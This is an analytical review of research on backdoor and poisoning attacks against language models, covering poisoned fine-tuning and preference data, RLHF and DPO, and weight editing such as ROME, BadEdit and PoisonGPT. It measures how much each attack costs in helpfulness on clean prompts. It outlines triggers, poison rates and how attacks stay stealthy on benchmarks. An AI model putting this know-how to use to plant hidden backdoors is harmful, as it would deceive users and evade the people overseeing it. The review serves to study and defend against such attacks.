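The drop of 0.2 or 0.3 marks between 5% and 20% poison is within the range of losses from compressing a model, which users routinely accept to save memory. *CLEANGEN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested defences on five backdoored models built with attacks from 2023 and 2024. One defence, storing the weights at 4-bit precision, lowered scores on the first turn of MT-Bench by 0.12 to 0.53 marks, with an average of 0.30.

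The same experiments show roughly how clean fine-tuning affects chat scores. Another defence trained the backdoored models on 2,000 clean examples for three passes, and no score changed by more than 0.07 marks. A light round of fine-tuning on decent data can therefore leave chat scores almost unchanged, though 14 passes might not.

The undefended models scored between 5.02 and 6.31. Two of them had been poisoned with Virtual Prompt Injection, a 2023 attack whose trigger is a topic. The one made to be negative about Joe Biden scored 5.08, and the one made to add a useless print statement to Python code scored 5.02. A model poisoned with AutoPoison, also from 2023, scored 6.10. The study includes no clean versions of these models, so we can't tell how far any of their scores fell.

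Ranking attacks by these scores would be misleading. The AutoPoison model scored a full point higher than the other two, even though its poison rate was 10% and theirs was only 1%. It started from Llama 2 and was trained on responses written by GPT-4, while the others started from the first Llama and were trained on Alpaca. The base model and the ordinary examples probably affected the scores far more than the poison did.

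AutoPoison's payload is itself a loss of helpfulness for ordinary users, even if it barely lowers the judge model's score. The attacker wants the model to mention McDonald's, and the prompt needs no special phrase to trigger this. When asked what a polygon is, the model gave a passable definition and then used the restaurant's logo as an example. The brand appeared in 20% of the test responses.

### What makes the loss larger?

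More poison seems to increase the loss, but probably not in proportion. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the extra loss had appeared at a 10% poison rate, and doubling the rate to 20% added almost nothing on average. The other studies don't show how the loss changes with the amount of poison. Hughes and colleagues trained models at 1, 5 and 10%, but reported benchmark changes by payload, not by poison rate. Sun and colleagues tried 20 poisoned examples instead of 10, but only to see whether the attack would work better.

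The amount of ordinary data may matter as much as the amount of poison. PoisonForge uses 100 ordinary examples for each poisoned one. Cao and colleagues used 20 harmful instructions, pairing each with a compliant answer when the trigger was present and a refusal when it was absent. They added 1,000 ordinary conversations for Llama-2-7B-chat and 600 for Llama-2-13B-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, or 50 and 30 per poisoned example. Zhang and colleagues used 18 ordinary examples per poisoned one at the lowest poison rate and 3 at the highest. The clearest sign of a loss comes from the mixtures with the least ordinary data, but the studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove much. A better experiment would keep 900 ordinary conversations in every training set and vary the number of poisoned ones.

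Larger models are not clearly more or less affected than smaller ones. In PoisonForge, scores moved by an average of 0.6 points in either direction for the 2B model and 0.9 for the 32B model, and the largest changes were at 7B and 14B. The choice of model can matter more than its size. Gemma lost an average of 0.45 marks in the MT-Bench experiments, more than twice as much as any of the other three models.

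A more effective backdoor doesn't necessarily do more damage to benchmark scores. In PoisonForge, Mistral-7B was the most resistant model, with a best attack success rate of 57%, but its benchmark scores changed the most, by 2.0 points on average. Qwen-3-8B had the highest attack success rate, at 91.5%, and its scores changed by 0.8 points.

Sun and colleagues also compared two ways of fine-tuning on three of their models. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. On average, the nine benchmark scores fell by 0.5 points with LoRA and rose by 0.4 with full fine-tuning.

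The backdoor mostly failed to take hold with full fine-tuning, so this result is weak evidence in favor of that method. The average attack success rate was 4.7%, against 43.1% with LoRA. Sun and colleagues think that spreading the changes over all the weights dilutes the poison. But their full fine-tuning also used a learning rate ten times lower, which may be enough to explain why the models changed less in every respect. A fair comparison would require adjusting the training until both methods produced equally reliable backdoors, then comparing benchmark scores.

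Trying to protect clean behaviour can lower benchmark scores. When Hughes and colleagues added a constraint meant to hold it fixed, the scores of their 8B models roughly halved. On ARC and HellaSwag, scores fell to about the level of guessing.

All these measurements concern fine-tuning. An attacker could also plant poisoned documents in the data for pretraining, the much longer first stage in which a model learns language from a huge amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* argues that an attacker doesn't need many more documents when the dataset is larger. The poison could then be a far smaller share of the data than in any of the fine-tuning experiments. By the reasoning above, the loss on clean prompts should be smaller still. It would also be much harder to measure, because a matched clean control would require pretraining a second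 model from scratch, and the two models would differ by chance as well as by the poison.

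## How far does poisoned preference data reduce helpfulness?

An attacker who poisons instruction-tuning data writes an answer for the model to copy, while one who poisons preference data may only get to choose which of two answers is labeled better. Developers use these labels in two ways, and a poisoned pair affects the model's answers to clean prompts differently in each.

The older way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score. For each pair, training lowers the loss

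$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big).$$

Here *x* is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response marked better, $y_l$ is the one marked worse, and $r_\phi$ is the score from a reward model with weights φ. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both responses get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the response marked better scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13.

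The language model then writes its own responses to a set of prompts, and training adjusts its weights θ to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the model's responses, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response *y*. The second term penalizes drift from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures the drift, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

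Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began, and β now sets how far the better response's logarithm must exceed the other's before the loss levels off.

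In RLHF, the reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so poisoned preference pairs that train it to favour harmful answers after a trigger can also shift its scores for clean prompts. Reinforcement learning can then magnify a small shift because it keeps making high-scoring responses more likely. A style that the reward model slightly overrates can end up in most of the language model's replies.

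DPO has a different weakness, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the better response by 10 and that of the worse one by 50. With β = 0.1, the resulting gap of 40 reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.02, but the better response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. The lost probability has gone to other texts, whose quality does not affect the loss.

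### Reward models that pass the clean test

The first studies of poisoned preferences examined RLHF, and most of their evidence about clean prompts comes from reward models. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who adds the word "SUDO" to some prompts and marks the more harmful reply as better. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, a 7B reward model ranked 27% of triggered pairs correctly, down from 73%. On clean pairs, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.1%, while that of a 13B reward model fell from 76.6% to 75.2%. The test set had about 2,200 pairs, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.9 points, so both changes could be noise.

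Rando and Tramèr then trained language models using the poisoned reward models and scored their replies to 224 test prompts with a clean reward model. The average score on clean prompts held steady as the poison rate rose. But the clean reward model was trained only on judgements of harmlessness, so a harmless but unhelpful reply could still score well.

A steady harmlessness score doesn't show that poisoned models stayed helpful, because a reply can be both harmless and useless. Rando and Tramèr print the replies of a 7B and a 13B model, both trained at a 10% poison rate, to eight harmful requests without the trigger, such as how to steal clothes from a shop. Fifteen of the 16 replies are just three dots, which is safe but a poor way to refuse. It isn't clear that the poison caused this, because the unpoisoned models often replied "Sorry, what?" to the same requests. Rando and Tramèr describe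 RLHF as brittle and prone to such degenerate replies.

Accuracy on clean pairs may not reveal even a large change in what the reward model favours. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs that favoured replies praising or criticising a chosen target, such as Coca Cola or refugees. The attack has no trigger word, so the praise or criticism can appear in reply to any prompt. They poisoned two datasets: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations with paired replies, and SHP, which takes its preferences from Reddit votes.

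| Reward model's choice | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reply in a clean pair | 71.8% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Planted reply over the original good one | 22.2% | 87.8% | 64.7% | 89.8% |

The poisoned reward models were as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary pairs, but they nearly always scored a reply with the planted opinion above a good reply without it. Ordinary test pairs seldom contain the planted opinion, so they don't reveal this preference, though the language model can still learn it during training. Baumgärtner and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each prompt and trained the language model on the highest-scoring one. In most of their experiments, one round of this training doubled the frequency of the planted opinions. A user who asks for a recipe and gets a paragraph praising Shell has received a worse answer,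 even if the reward model is accurate on ordinary pairs.

Reply length is another ambiguous measure of helpfulness. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset so that the reward model would favour longer replies, which take more computation to generate. In the version without a trigger, the average reply grew from 63 to 86 tokens. The extra tokens could be useful detail or padding.

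The two safety measures gave conflicting results. The average score from a clean reward model improved from 2.54 to 2.69, but the share of replies that a separate classifier labeled harmful rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. Since the measures conflict even on harmlessness, neither is a good substitute for a measure of helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues also made a version triggered by questions that begin with "How". The poisoned model's reply was longer than the clean model's on 70% of the triggered prompts and 54% of the others. If the poisoning had no effect on prompts without the trigger, the second figure should be about 50%, so the effect on those prompts was probably small.

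### Helpfulness against a clean control

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, came closer to testing helpfulness directly. They used DPO to train 22 open models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and compared each with a matched clean control. The trigger in the main experiments was the question "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt.

One of their two attacks makes the model worse on purpose. It flips the labels of 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, so that triggered replies get worse on one of these. A reward model called ArmoRM then scores the replies to 2,000 test prompts. The stealth score is

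$$SS = 1 - \left|r_{\text{no trigger}} - r_{\text{clean}}\right|,$$

where the first *r* is the backdoored model's average score on clean prompts and the second is the control's.

In the attack on helpfulness, the trigger lowered the score by between 21 and 58 points out of 100. On clean prompts, the backdoored models differed from their controls by 0.26 points on average and 0.88 at most. Differences this small may be noise. If a backdoored model's score and its control's score for the same prompt typically differ by 10 points, the standard error over 2,000 prompts is about 0.2 points.

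The attacks on the other three qualities had slightly larger side effects. Fu and colleagues write that clean behaviour typically changes by no more than 2%, and 84 of their 88 combinations of model and quality stay within that limit. The largest exception is a 3.2-point change in the honesty of Yi-1.5-6B. The stealth score does not distinguish gains from losses, so these changes could be improvements.

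In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Fu and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B with HH-RLHF instead of UltraFeedback, using DPO and four related algorithms. The clean-prompt helpfulness score differed from the control's by 12.3 points with DPO and by 8.5 to 21.4 points with the others. On UltraFeedback, the same model's score had changed by 0.2 points. The stealth score again does not show whether helpfulness rose or fell, but a 12-point change in either direction means the backdoor affected clean behaviour.

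The paper doesn't explain the contrast, which may come from the choice of pairs. In UltraFeedback, the researchers flipped the labels on pairs whose two responses were about equally good overall, so the model learned little about general quality from the wrong labels. HH-RLHF lacks UltraFeedback's detailed ratings, so flipping its labels may more often have marked a plainly worse response as better.

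The other attack poisons 3% of HH-RLHF to make the model mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration after the trigger. Its stealth score compares only how often the chosen word appears in replies to clean prompts. It doesn't measure quality, so a model could score perfectly even if all its answers had become wrong. In 78 of the 88 cases, the rate was within 2 percentage points of the control's. The worst case was Llama-2-13B, which mentioned Starbucks in about 16% of its replies to clean prompts, while its control did so in three of 8,552.

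An average over ordinary test prompts also doesn't show how helpful a model is on prompts that happen to resemble the trigger. Fu and colleagues tried six paraphrases of "What do you think?" on two models with the helpfulness backdoor. The table shows how many points helpfulness fell from clean scores of about 63.

| Question at the end of the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| What do you think? (the trigger) | 48.0 | 50.2 |
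| What are your thoughts? | 19.2 | 29.2 |
| What's your opinion on this? | 14.3 | 23.5 |
| What's your take on the matter? | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| Can you share your perspective? | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| How would you interpret this? | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| How do you see it? | 2.4 | 6.5 |

The added question may itself change the score by a point or two, so the last few rows are weak evidence. But adding "What are your thoughts?" lowered Qwen's helpfulness score by nearly half, and people often type such questions without knowing about any backdoor.

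An experiment with dates gave a similar result. The poisoned prompts said the current year was 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones said it was 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness when the prompt gave any year from 2020 to 2023, but 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, though neither year appeared in the poisoned data. Prompts with those two years are clean by the usual definition, yet the model lost about half its helpfulness on them.

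Fu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge which replies were more helpful, a method closer to how people compare chat models. Qwen-1.5-14B's win rate against the dataset's preferred replies fell from 58% to between 26% and 51%, depending on the planted word. These comparisons used prompts containing the trigger, so the drop is damage from the payload rather than a loss of helpfulness on clean prompts.

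### Supervised and preference training on one model

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* applies both supervised fine-tuning and DPO to Llama-2-7B-chat, so the two methods can be compared. The attacker is assumed to build the model and can poison any share of the data, so the poison rates are 5, 33, 50 and 100%. The backdoor is meant to make the model praise or criticize abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. The paper measures quality only with MMLU, on which the original model scores 46%, so the results don't cover the helpfulness of the backdoored models' chat replies.

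The study includes plain supervised fine-tuning and DPO, Virtual Prompt Injection (the topic-triggered attack from 2023), and two attacks with trigger words. The Composite Backdoor Attack requires several trigger words at once, while EmbedX links different words to one learned trigger. Each attack has a plain version, in which the target answer contains only the planted opinion, and a concatenated version, in which the planted opinion follows an ordinary answer.

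The table gives MMLU scores in per cent. Each average covers three topics and four poison rates, and the last column shows the lowest of each attack's 48 scores.

| Attack | Praise, plain | Praise, concatenated | Criticism, plain | Criticism, concatenated | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 46.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 46 |
| EmbedX | 44.9 | 43.9 | 43.4 | 44.0 | 40 |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | 44.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 44 |
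| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.5 | 43.7 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 41 |
| DPO | 40.5 | 42.8 | 35.7 | 42.7 | 19 |

(The paper prints an average of 39% for concatenated DPO with criticism, but the 12 scores behind it average 43%.)

Of the 240 scores, 225 are within 5 points of the original model's. Of the other 15, 13 come from models trained with plain DPO. Three models trained this way to criticise Biden scored 19, 21 and 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The paper's claim that all the attacks score highly on utility is wrong for these models but fair for most of the others.

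A score of 19% on a four-option test is odd, because random guessing should get about 25%. If the evaluation read the answer from generated text, many replies may have contained no readable letter. The model that scored 21% was also the most critical of Biden of all the DPO models, with a negativity score of 0.61, compared with 0.13 for the original. But the judge rated only negativity, so we can't tell from the negativity score whether the replies still made sense.

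### Is the poison responsible?

The baseline is the chat model before any of this fine-tuning, so these losses include the effect of fine-tuning in general. For supervised fine-tuning, that effect probably accounts for most of the 2.6-point loss, because the average score fell only from 43.6% at a 5% poison rate to 43.2% at 100%. Models backdoored with the Composite Backdoor Attack scored 44% at every rate.

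Plain DPO has no steady trend either. Its average was 37% at a 5% poison rate, 40% at 33%, 41% at 50% and 34% at 100%. The three collapsed models had poison rates of 5, 33 and 100%, while the one at 50% scored 41%. This looks like unstable training, and running more seeds would help to confirm that. A DPO run on harmless pairs with the same settings would show whether the instability is related to the poison.

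Concatenation helps DPO a lot, and its loss function suggests why. Call the model's ordinary answer *a* and the planted text *t*. In the plain version, *t* is the better response and *a* the worse one, so training can lower the loss by making the model's ordinary way of writing less likely. In the concatenated version, the better response is *a* followed by *t*, and its log-probability splits into two parts:

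$$\log \pi_\theta(a, t \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(t \mid x, a).$$

The worse response is *a* alone, so *a* appears on both sides of the DPO loss and cancels out. Training no longer pushes *a* down, apart from the marker that ends the answer, and only has to make *t* more likely after *a*. The paper also credits the shared beginning, saying it makes the planted behaviour easier to pick out, but doesn't test either explanation. Tracking the probability of *a* during training would be a simple check.

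The researchers' choice of β may have made the problem worse. At their value of 0.01, the better response needs a lead of 200 in log-probability to bring the loss down to 0.13, while at 0.1 it needs a lead of only 20. A low β therefore leaves much more room to lower the probability of ordinary answers. The supervised and DPO runs also used different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs, so the table doesn't show that DPO is inherently more harmful.

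Virtual Prompt Injection scored 46% in all 48 cases. The paper attributes this to the attack's training answers, which came from GPT-4, while the supervised and DPO data came from Llama itself. Better answers could explain why the score didn't fall, but it is still surprising that it never moved by a full point, given how much fine-tuning changed the other scores.

As in PoisonForge, a stronger payload doesn't necessarily reduce utility more. With topic-triggered praise, Virtual Prompt Injection produced the most praise and lost nothing on MMLU. DPO's praise backdoor failed, leaving replies slightly more negative than the original model's, yet its plain version still lost 5.5 points. The paper concludes that effectiveness reduces utility because it found a correlation of −0.88 between effectiveness and MMLU for this attack. But it measures effectiveness with the negativity score, which is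 low when a praise backdoor succeeds. The average scores give a correlation of about −0.9 if the negativity score isn't reversed, so the paper seems to have misinterpreted the sign.

The paper also mentions backdoored models that beat the baseline, but they do so only with CleanGen, a defence that replaces suspicious tokens with those of a clean model while the backdoored model is answering. Some models trained by supervised fine-tuning or DPO then scored 47 or 48%. The researchers infer that backdoor training improved the models. A simpler explanation is that the clean model supplied many of the answers, since one of the collapsed DPO models went from 19% to 47% with CleanGen.

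CROW, a defence that fine-tunes the backdoored model to make its internal activations more consistent from layer to layer, had the opposite effect. After treatment, the supervised models averaged 32%, against the same comparison figure of 46%. That figure is apparently the score of an untreated model, so some of the loss may come from CROW itself.

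## How much does editing a backdoor into the weights cost?

Fine-tuning changes many weights over many small steps, and an attacker can limit the harm to performance on clean prompts only indirectly, by choosing the training examples. In model editing, the attacker decides what one layer should output when the trigger appears, then solves for a change to that layer's weights that produces this output and disturbs the layer's other outputs as little as possible. In theory, editing should therefore reduce performance on clean prompts less than fine-tuning does.

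### A computed update

Each layer of a language model contains a small network that processes one token at a time. Editing methods change the second of its two weight matrices, *W*. For each token, the first half of the network produces a list of numbers *k*, and *W* turns it into another list, *v* = *Wk*. Researchers call *k* the key and *v* the value because they think of the network as a memory. A key that represents "the capital of Peru" retrieves a value that makes "Lima" more likely.

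To plant a backdoor, the attacker needs a key *k*\* that represents the trigger and a value *v*\* that makes the payload likely. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a 2022 method for changing facts, then changes *W* as follows, in the notation of Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DualEdit*:

$$\widehat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}, \qquad C = K_0K_0^\top.$$

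The columns of $K_0$ are keys from a sample of ordinary text. If the new matrix multiplies *k*\*, the fraction simplifies to *v*\* − *Wk*\*, so the output is exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output changes by the same vector, *v*\* − *Wk*\*, times a factor

$$s(k) = \frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

The factor is 1 for the trigger and 0 for an input that the edit leaves alone.

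The matrix *C* reduces the edit's effect on inputs that are common in the sample but increases its effect on rare ones. Suppose that keys had only two numbers, that ordinary text used the first ten times as strongly as the second, and that the trigger's key were (1, 1). Without *C*, an input with the key (1, 0) or (0, 1) would get half of the change. With *C*, the update avoids the direction that ordinary text uses most, so an input with the key (1, 0) gets about 1% of the change and one with the key (0, 1) gets about 99%.

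Real keys have thousands of numbers, but the trade-off remains. Over all the keys in the sample, the squared factors add up to

$$\sum_i s(k_i)^2 = \frac{1}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

No other update that maps *k*\* to *v*\* gives a smaller total, but the total is not zero if the sample's keys span every direction. It is smaller when the trigger's key is unlike the keys of ordinary text, which is one reason to expect a nonsense string to do less damage than a common word.

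The protection also depends on the sample, which may contain little code or casual chat if it comes from Wikipedia. The calculation covers only the edited layer's output, but later layers can amplify a small disturbance there.

### BadEdit

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), which is separate from the BackdoorLLM benchmark, applied this idea to GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. Both are text-completion models with no chat training. For each backdoor, the researchers took 15 examples of a task, made a copy of each with the trigger "tq" and the attacker's answer, and applied the edits in five successive batches, each changing three neighbouring layers. This took two minutes for GPT-2-XL and about six for GPT-J.

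Two differences from ROME should help BadEdit on clean prompts. Each batch includes edits that reinforce the right answers to the clean examples. For a single key, BadEdit's formula also amounts to ROME's with 1 added to the denominator, which keeps the weight change from becoming very large when ROME's denominator is close to zero.

The four backdoors targeted the sentiment of film reviews, the topics of news stories, statements about people's mother tongues and opinions on various subjects. On the first three tasks, Li and colleagues report 16 scores on clean prompts, some of them after further instruction tuning. These scores fell by at most 0.61 points from the original model's and rose by at most 1.05, which supports their claim of a drop under 1%.

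The claim doesn't extend to the three newer models in the paper's appendix. On the mother-tongue task, accuracy dropped by 3.17% for Falcon-7B, 2.29% for Llama-2-7B and 1.12% for Llama-2-13B. The 13B model also lost 1.63% on film reviews.

The opinion task has no right answers, so the researchers compared each model's replies before and after the edit. The wording was 98% similar for GPT-2-XL and 96% for GPT-J. But they capped replies at 30 tokens, so a model that became incoherent after that point would still have scored well.

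Most of the other tests need only a label or a short phrase as an answer. They don't measure chat quality or long reasoning, where a model has to build on its own earlier text. GPT-2-XL and GPT-J weren't very good at either before editing, so testing them on these skills would have provided little evidence about current models.

### Editing and poisoned training on the same models

Li and colleagues also planted the film-review backdoor by fine-tuning, which allows a direct comparison with editing. BadNet trains the whole model on poisoned data, LWP trains only the first few layers, and Logit Anchoring trains the whole model while keeping its outputs close to those of a clean model. In the version of the experiment shown here, these three methods used all 67,349 training reviews, half of them poisoned, and every backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. The table gives accuracy, in per cent,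 on two question-answering tests unrelated to film reviews.

| Version | GPT-2-XL, ZsRE | GPT-2-XL, CoQA | GPT-J, ZsRE | GPT-J, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.1 | 44.5 | 38.9 | 55.6 |
| BadEdit | 34.1 | 44.3 | 38.6 | 55.5 |
| BadNet | 28.0 | 31.6 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| LWP | 31.1 | 37.9 | 24.8 | 41.4 |
| Logit Anchoring | 28.9 | 33.4 | 27.1 | 44.1 |

Editing cost at most 0.3 points, while poisoned training cost between 3 and 15. On these two models, editing clearly did less damage.

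But the trained models' losses look more like the effect of training on a single narrow task than of the poison. Their training data contained only film reviews with one-word labels, and the experiment has no control trained on clean reviews alone. The amount of data also made little difference. GPT-2-XL lost 25% of its original CoQA score when BadNet used 15 reviews and 29% when it used all of them.

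Some of the 15-example results support this reading. Several of the trained models scored exactly 50.92% on film reviews, and one scored 49.08%. The two figures add up to 100%, so these models probably gave every review the same label.

Some of the damage was also reversible. On the mother-tongue task, BadNet training cut GPT-J's accuracy from 44.5% to 11.1%. After the researchers tuned both the backdoored model and the original on clean instructions, the backdoored model scored 38.6% and the original 45.9%. BadNet training had apparently left much of the knowledge in the model but made the model less likely to use it.

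An attacker who wanted to preserve performance on clean prompts would add ordinary data to the fine-tuning set. In PoisonForge, Sun and colleagues mixed the poison with examples of 20 ordinary tasks, and the average MMLU loss was only 0.4 points. BadEdit therefore has a large advantage over fine-tuning on poisoned data alone, but its advantage could be small when the attacker also includes ordinary data.

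### PoisonGPT

Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The topic itself is the trigger. They uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from EleutherAI, GPT-J's real developer, to show how easily somebody could download it by mistake.

The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin take this to mean that the two models perform equally well. But ToxiGen, the only benchmark they report, is about toxic language. It's unsurprising that a model can pass a toxicity test while being wrong about the moon landing, and the result doesn't show whether the model's other answers about history stayed the same. Their company was also developing a tool to certify where models come from, so it had something to gain from showing that benchmarks don't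 detect tampering.

### When an edit ruins the model

Studies of editing meant to update facts rather than plant backdoors have found much larger losses. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested four editing methods on three models and eight tasks, including maths problems, summaries and dialogue. With ROME, scores fluctuated but tended to fall as edits accumulated. Another method, KN, finds the neurons linked to a fact and adds scaled embedding vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) to them. A single KN edit brought LLaMA-1 7B's scores close to zero on every task.

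Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to excessive weight changes. They measured the changes that ROME made to GPT-2-XL's edited matrix:

| Edits | Total change | Weights changed by more than 7.7% | Weights changed by more than 17.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 52,245 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
| 15 | 63,248 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

The total is the sum of the absolute changes. Even a single edit is not small by this measure, since it changes a tenth of the matrix's weights by more than a sixth of their value.

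In the table, the weight changes and the damage both grow with the number of edits, so the table alone doesn't prove that the weight changes cause the damage. The researchers got better evidence by undoing part of each edit. They kept the 40% of changes that were largest relative to the original weights and cancelled the rest. The edits retained over 94% of their effectiveness, and the model did better on most of the general tasks, though sentiment analysis remained a problem.

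A single ROME edit can also destroy a model's performance. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested edits from CounterFact, a set of false facts, applying each one separately to the original model. A small fraction of the edits caused a collapse, 77 in GPT-2-XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B. The worst edit to Llama-2-7B lowered its HellaSwag score from 57% to 26%, about the level of guessing.

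The edits that damage the models look innocuous. In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, most involved a single common word at the start of the prompt. One, for example, changed the maker of Minecraft from Microsoft to IBM. In Llama-2-7B, they typically involved names ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

Yang and colleagues compared one collapsed model with one stable one and found far larger weight changes in the collapsed model, but they didn't establish what caused the collapse. ROME's formula could produce such changes because it includes a division, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge update.

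They then applied 107 edits in a row to Llama-2-7B, using either the facts that had caused collapses or ordinary facts. MEMIT extends ROME by spreading each change over several layers, and MEND uses a second network to predict the changes. All scores in the table are percentages except perplexity.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Perplexity | HellaSwag | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | Natural Questions |
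|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37 | 57.1 | 68.1 | 18.6 |
| ROME, ordinary facts | 38 | 56.6 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| MEMIT, ordinary facts | 100 | 47.5 | 49.2 | 1.2 |
| MEND, ordinary facts | 44,600 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME, hard facts | 119 billion | 26.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The number of edits alone is therefore a poor predictor of the damage. With ROME, 107 ordinary edits can lower scores by about a point, while one unlucky edit can ruin the model. The damage also depends on the editing method and the model. KN can fail immediately, and MEND failed on both ordinary and hard facts. Llama-2-7B had far fewer single-edit collapses than the two older models.

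The size of the weight change could explain most of this pattern. Many moderate changes add up to the same harm that one extreme change does immediately. This explanation doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because Gu and colleagues found that ROME also gradually degraded Llama-2-7B. They used a different set of facts and partly different tests, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

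BadEdit's five batches fit this account reasonably well. They all teach the model the same association, whereas each successive factual edit adds a new one. The formula also guards against extreme updates. An attacker can test the edited model and start again with another trigger if it has collapsed, so published backdoors are likely to come from the edits that went well.

A small drop in performance may also mean that the edit didn't work. GPT-2-XL kept working after 107 hard edits with MEMIT, but only 23 of them succeeded.

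### Perplexity as a warning sign

Running a set of benchmarks after every edit takes too long, so Yang and colleagues tested perplexity as a quicker check. They edited each model to produce versions at 23 levels of perplexity, and found that task scores generally fell as perplexity rose. They treat a perplexity above 1,000 as a sign of collapse, and the quickest version of their check needs only 50 sentences.

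Perplexity tracked lost performance more closely than locality, a standard measure of whether an edit changes the model's answers to unrelated questions. One edit to GPT-2-XL got a perfect locality score although it raised perplexity from 68 to 6,275 and cut accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, from 71% to 55%. Another edit got the worst possible locality score but barely changed perplexity or PIQA accuracy.

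The perplexity threshold of 1,000 detects only catastrophic damage, though. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of only 100 but had lost almost all its ability to answer questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. Perplexity is also an average over general text, so it can miss a change that affects only a few kinds of prompt.

### Edited chat models

More recent attacks edit chat models to make them comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025) measured how often their edited models complied with 1,174 harmful prompts without the trigger. The rate went from 10.1% to 10.9% in Llama-2-7B and from 21.5% to 19.9% in ChatGLM2-6B, changes that could both be noise. In Vicuna-7B it rose from 39.5% to 47.5%, about four standard errors. Chen and colleagues write that the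 rate stays within 5% of the clean model's on most models, which is accurate but leaves out that Vicuna-7B became noticeably less safe.

They also compared editing with poisoned RLHF on Llama-2-7B, using a poisoned model that Rando and Tramèr had trained separately and released. The edited and poisoned models differ in much more than the attack, so the comparison can't show which method harms performance less.

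Jiang and colleagues tested general ability more widely. Their method, DualEdit, uses a single edit to make the model more likely to agree and less likely to refuse after the trigger. The table shows the change in accuracy on clean benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Test | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.24 | −1.14 | −3.02 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | +2.06 | −4.47 | +1.15 |
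| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | −0.37 | −6.00 | −3.10 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | +0.03 | −0.53 | −2.30 |
| GSM8K | +2.05 | −1.36 | −4.67 |
| ARC, Easy set | −0.04 | −0.38 | −1.64 |
| ARC, Challenge set | −0.35 | +0.43 | −7.14 |
| Average | +0.45 | −1.92 | −2.96 |

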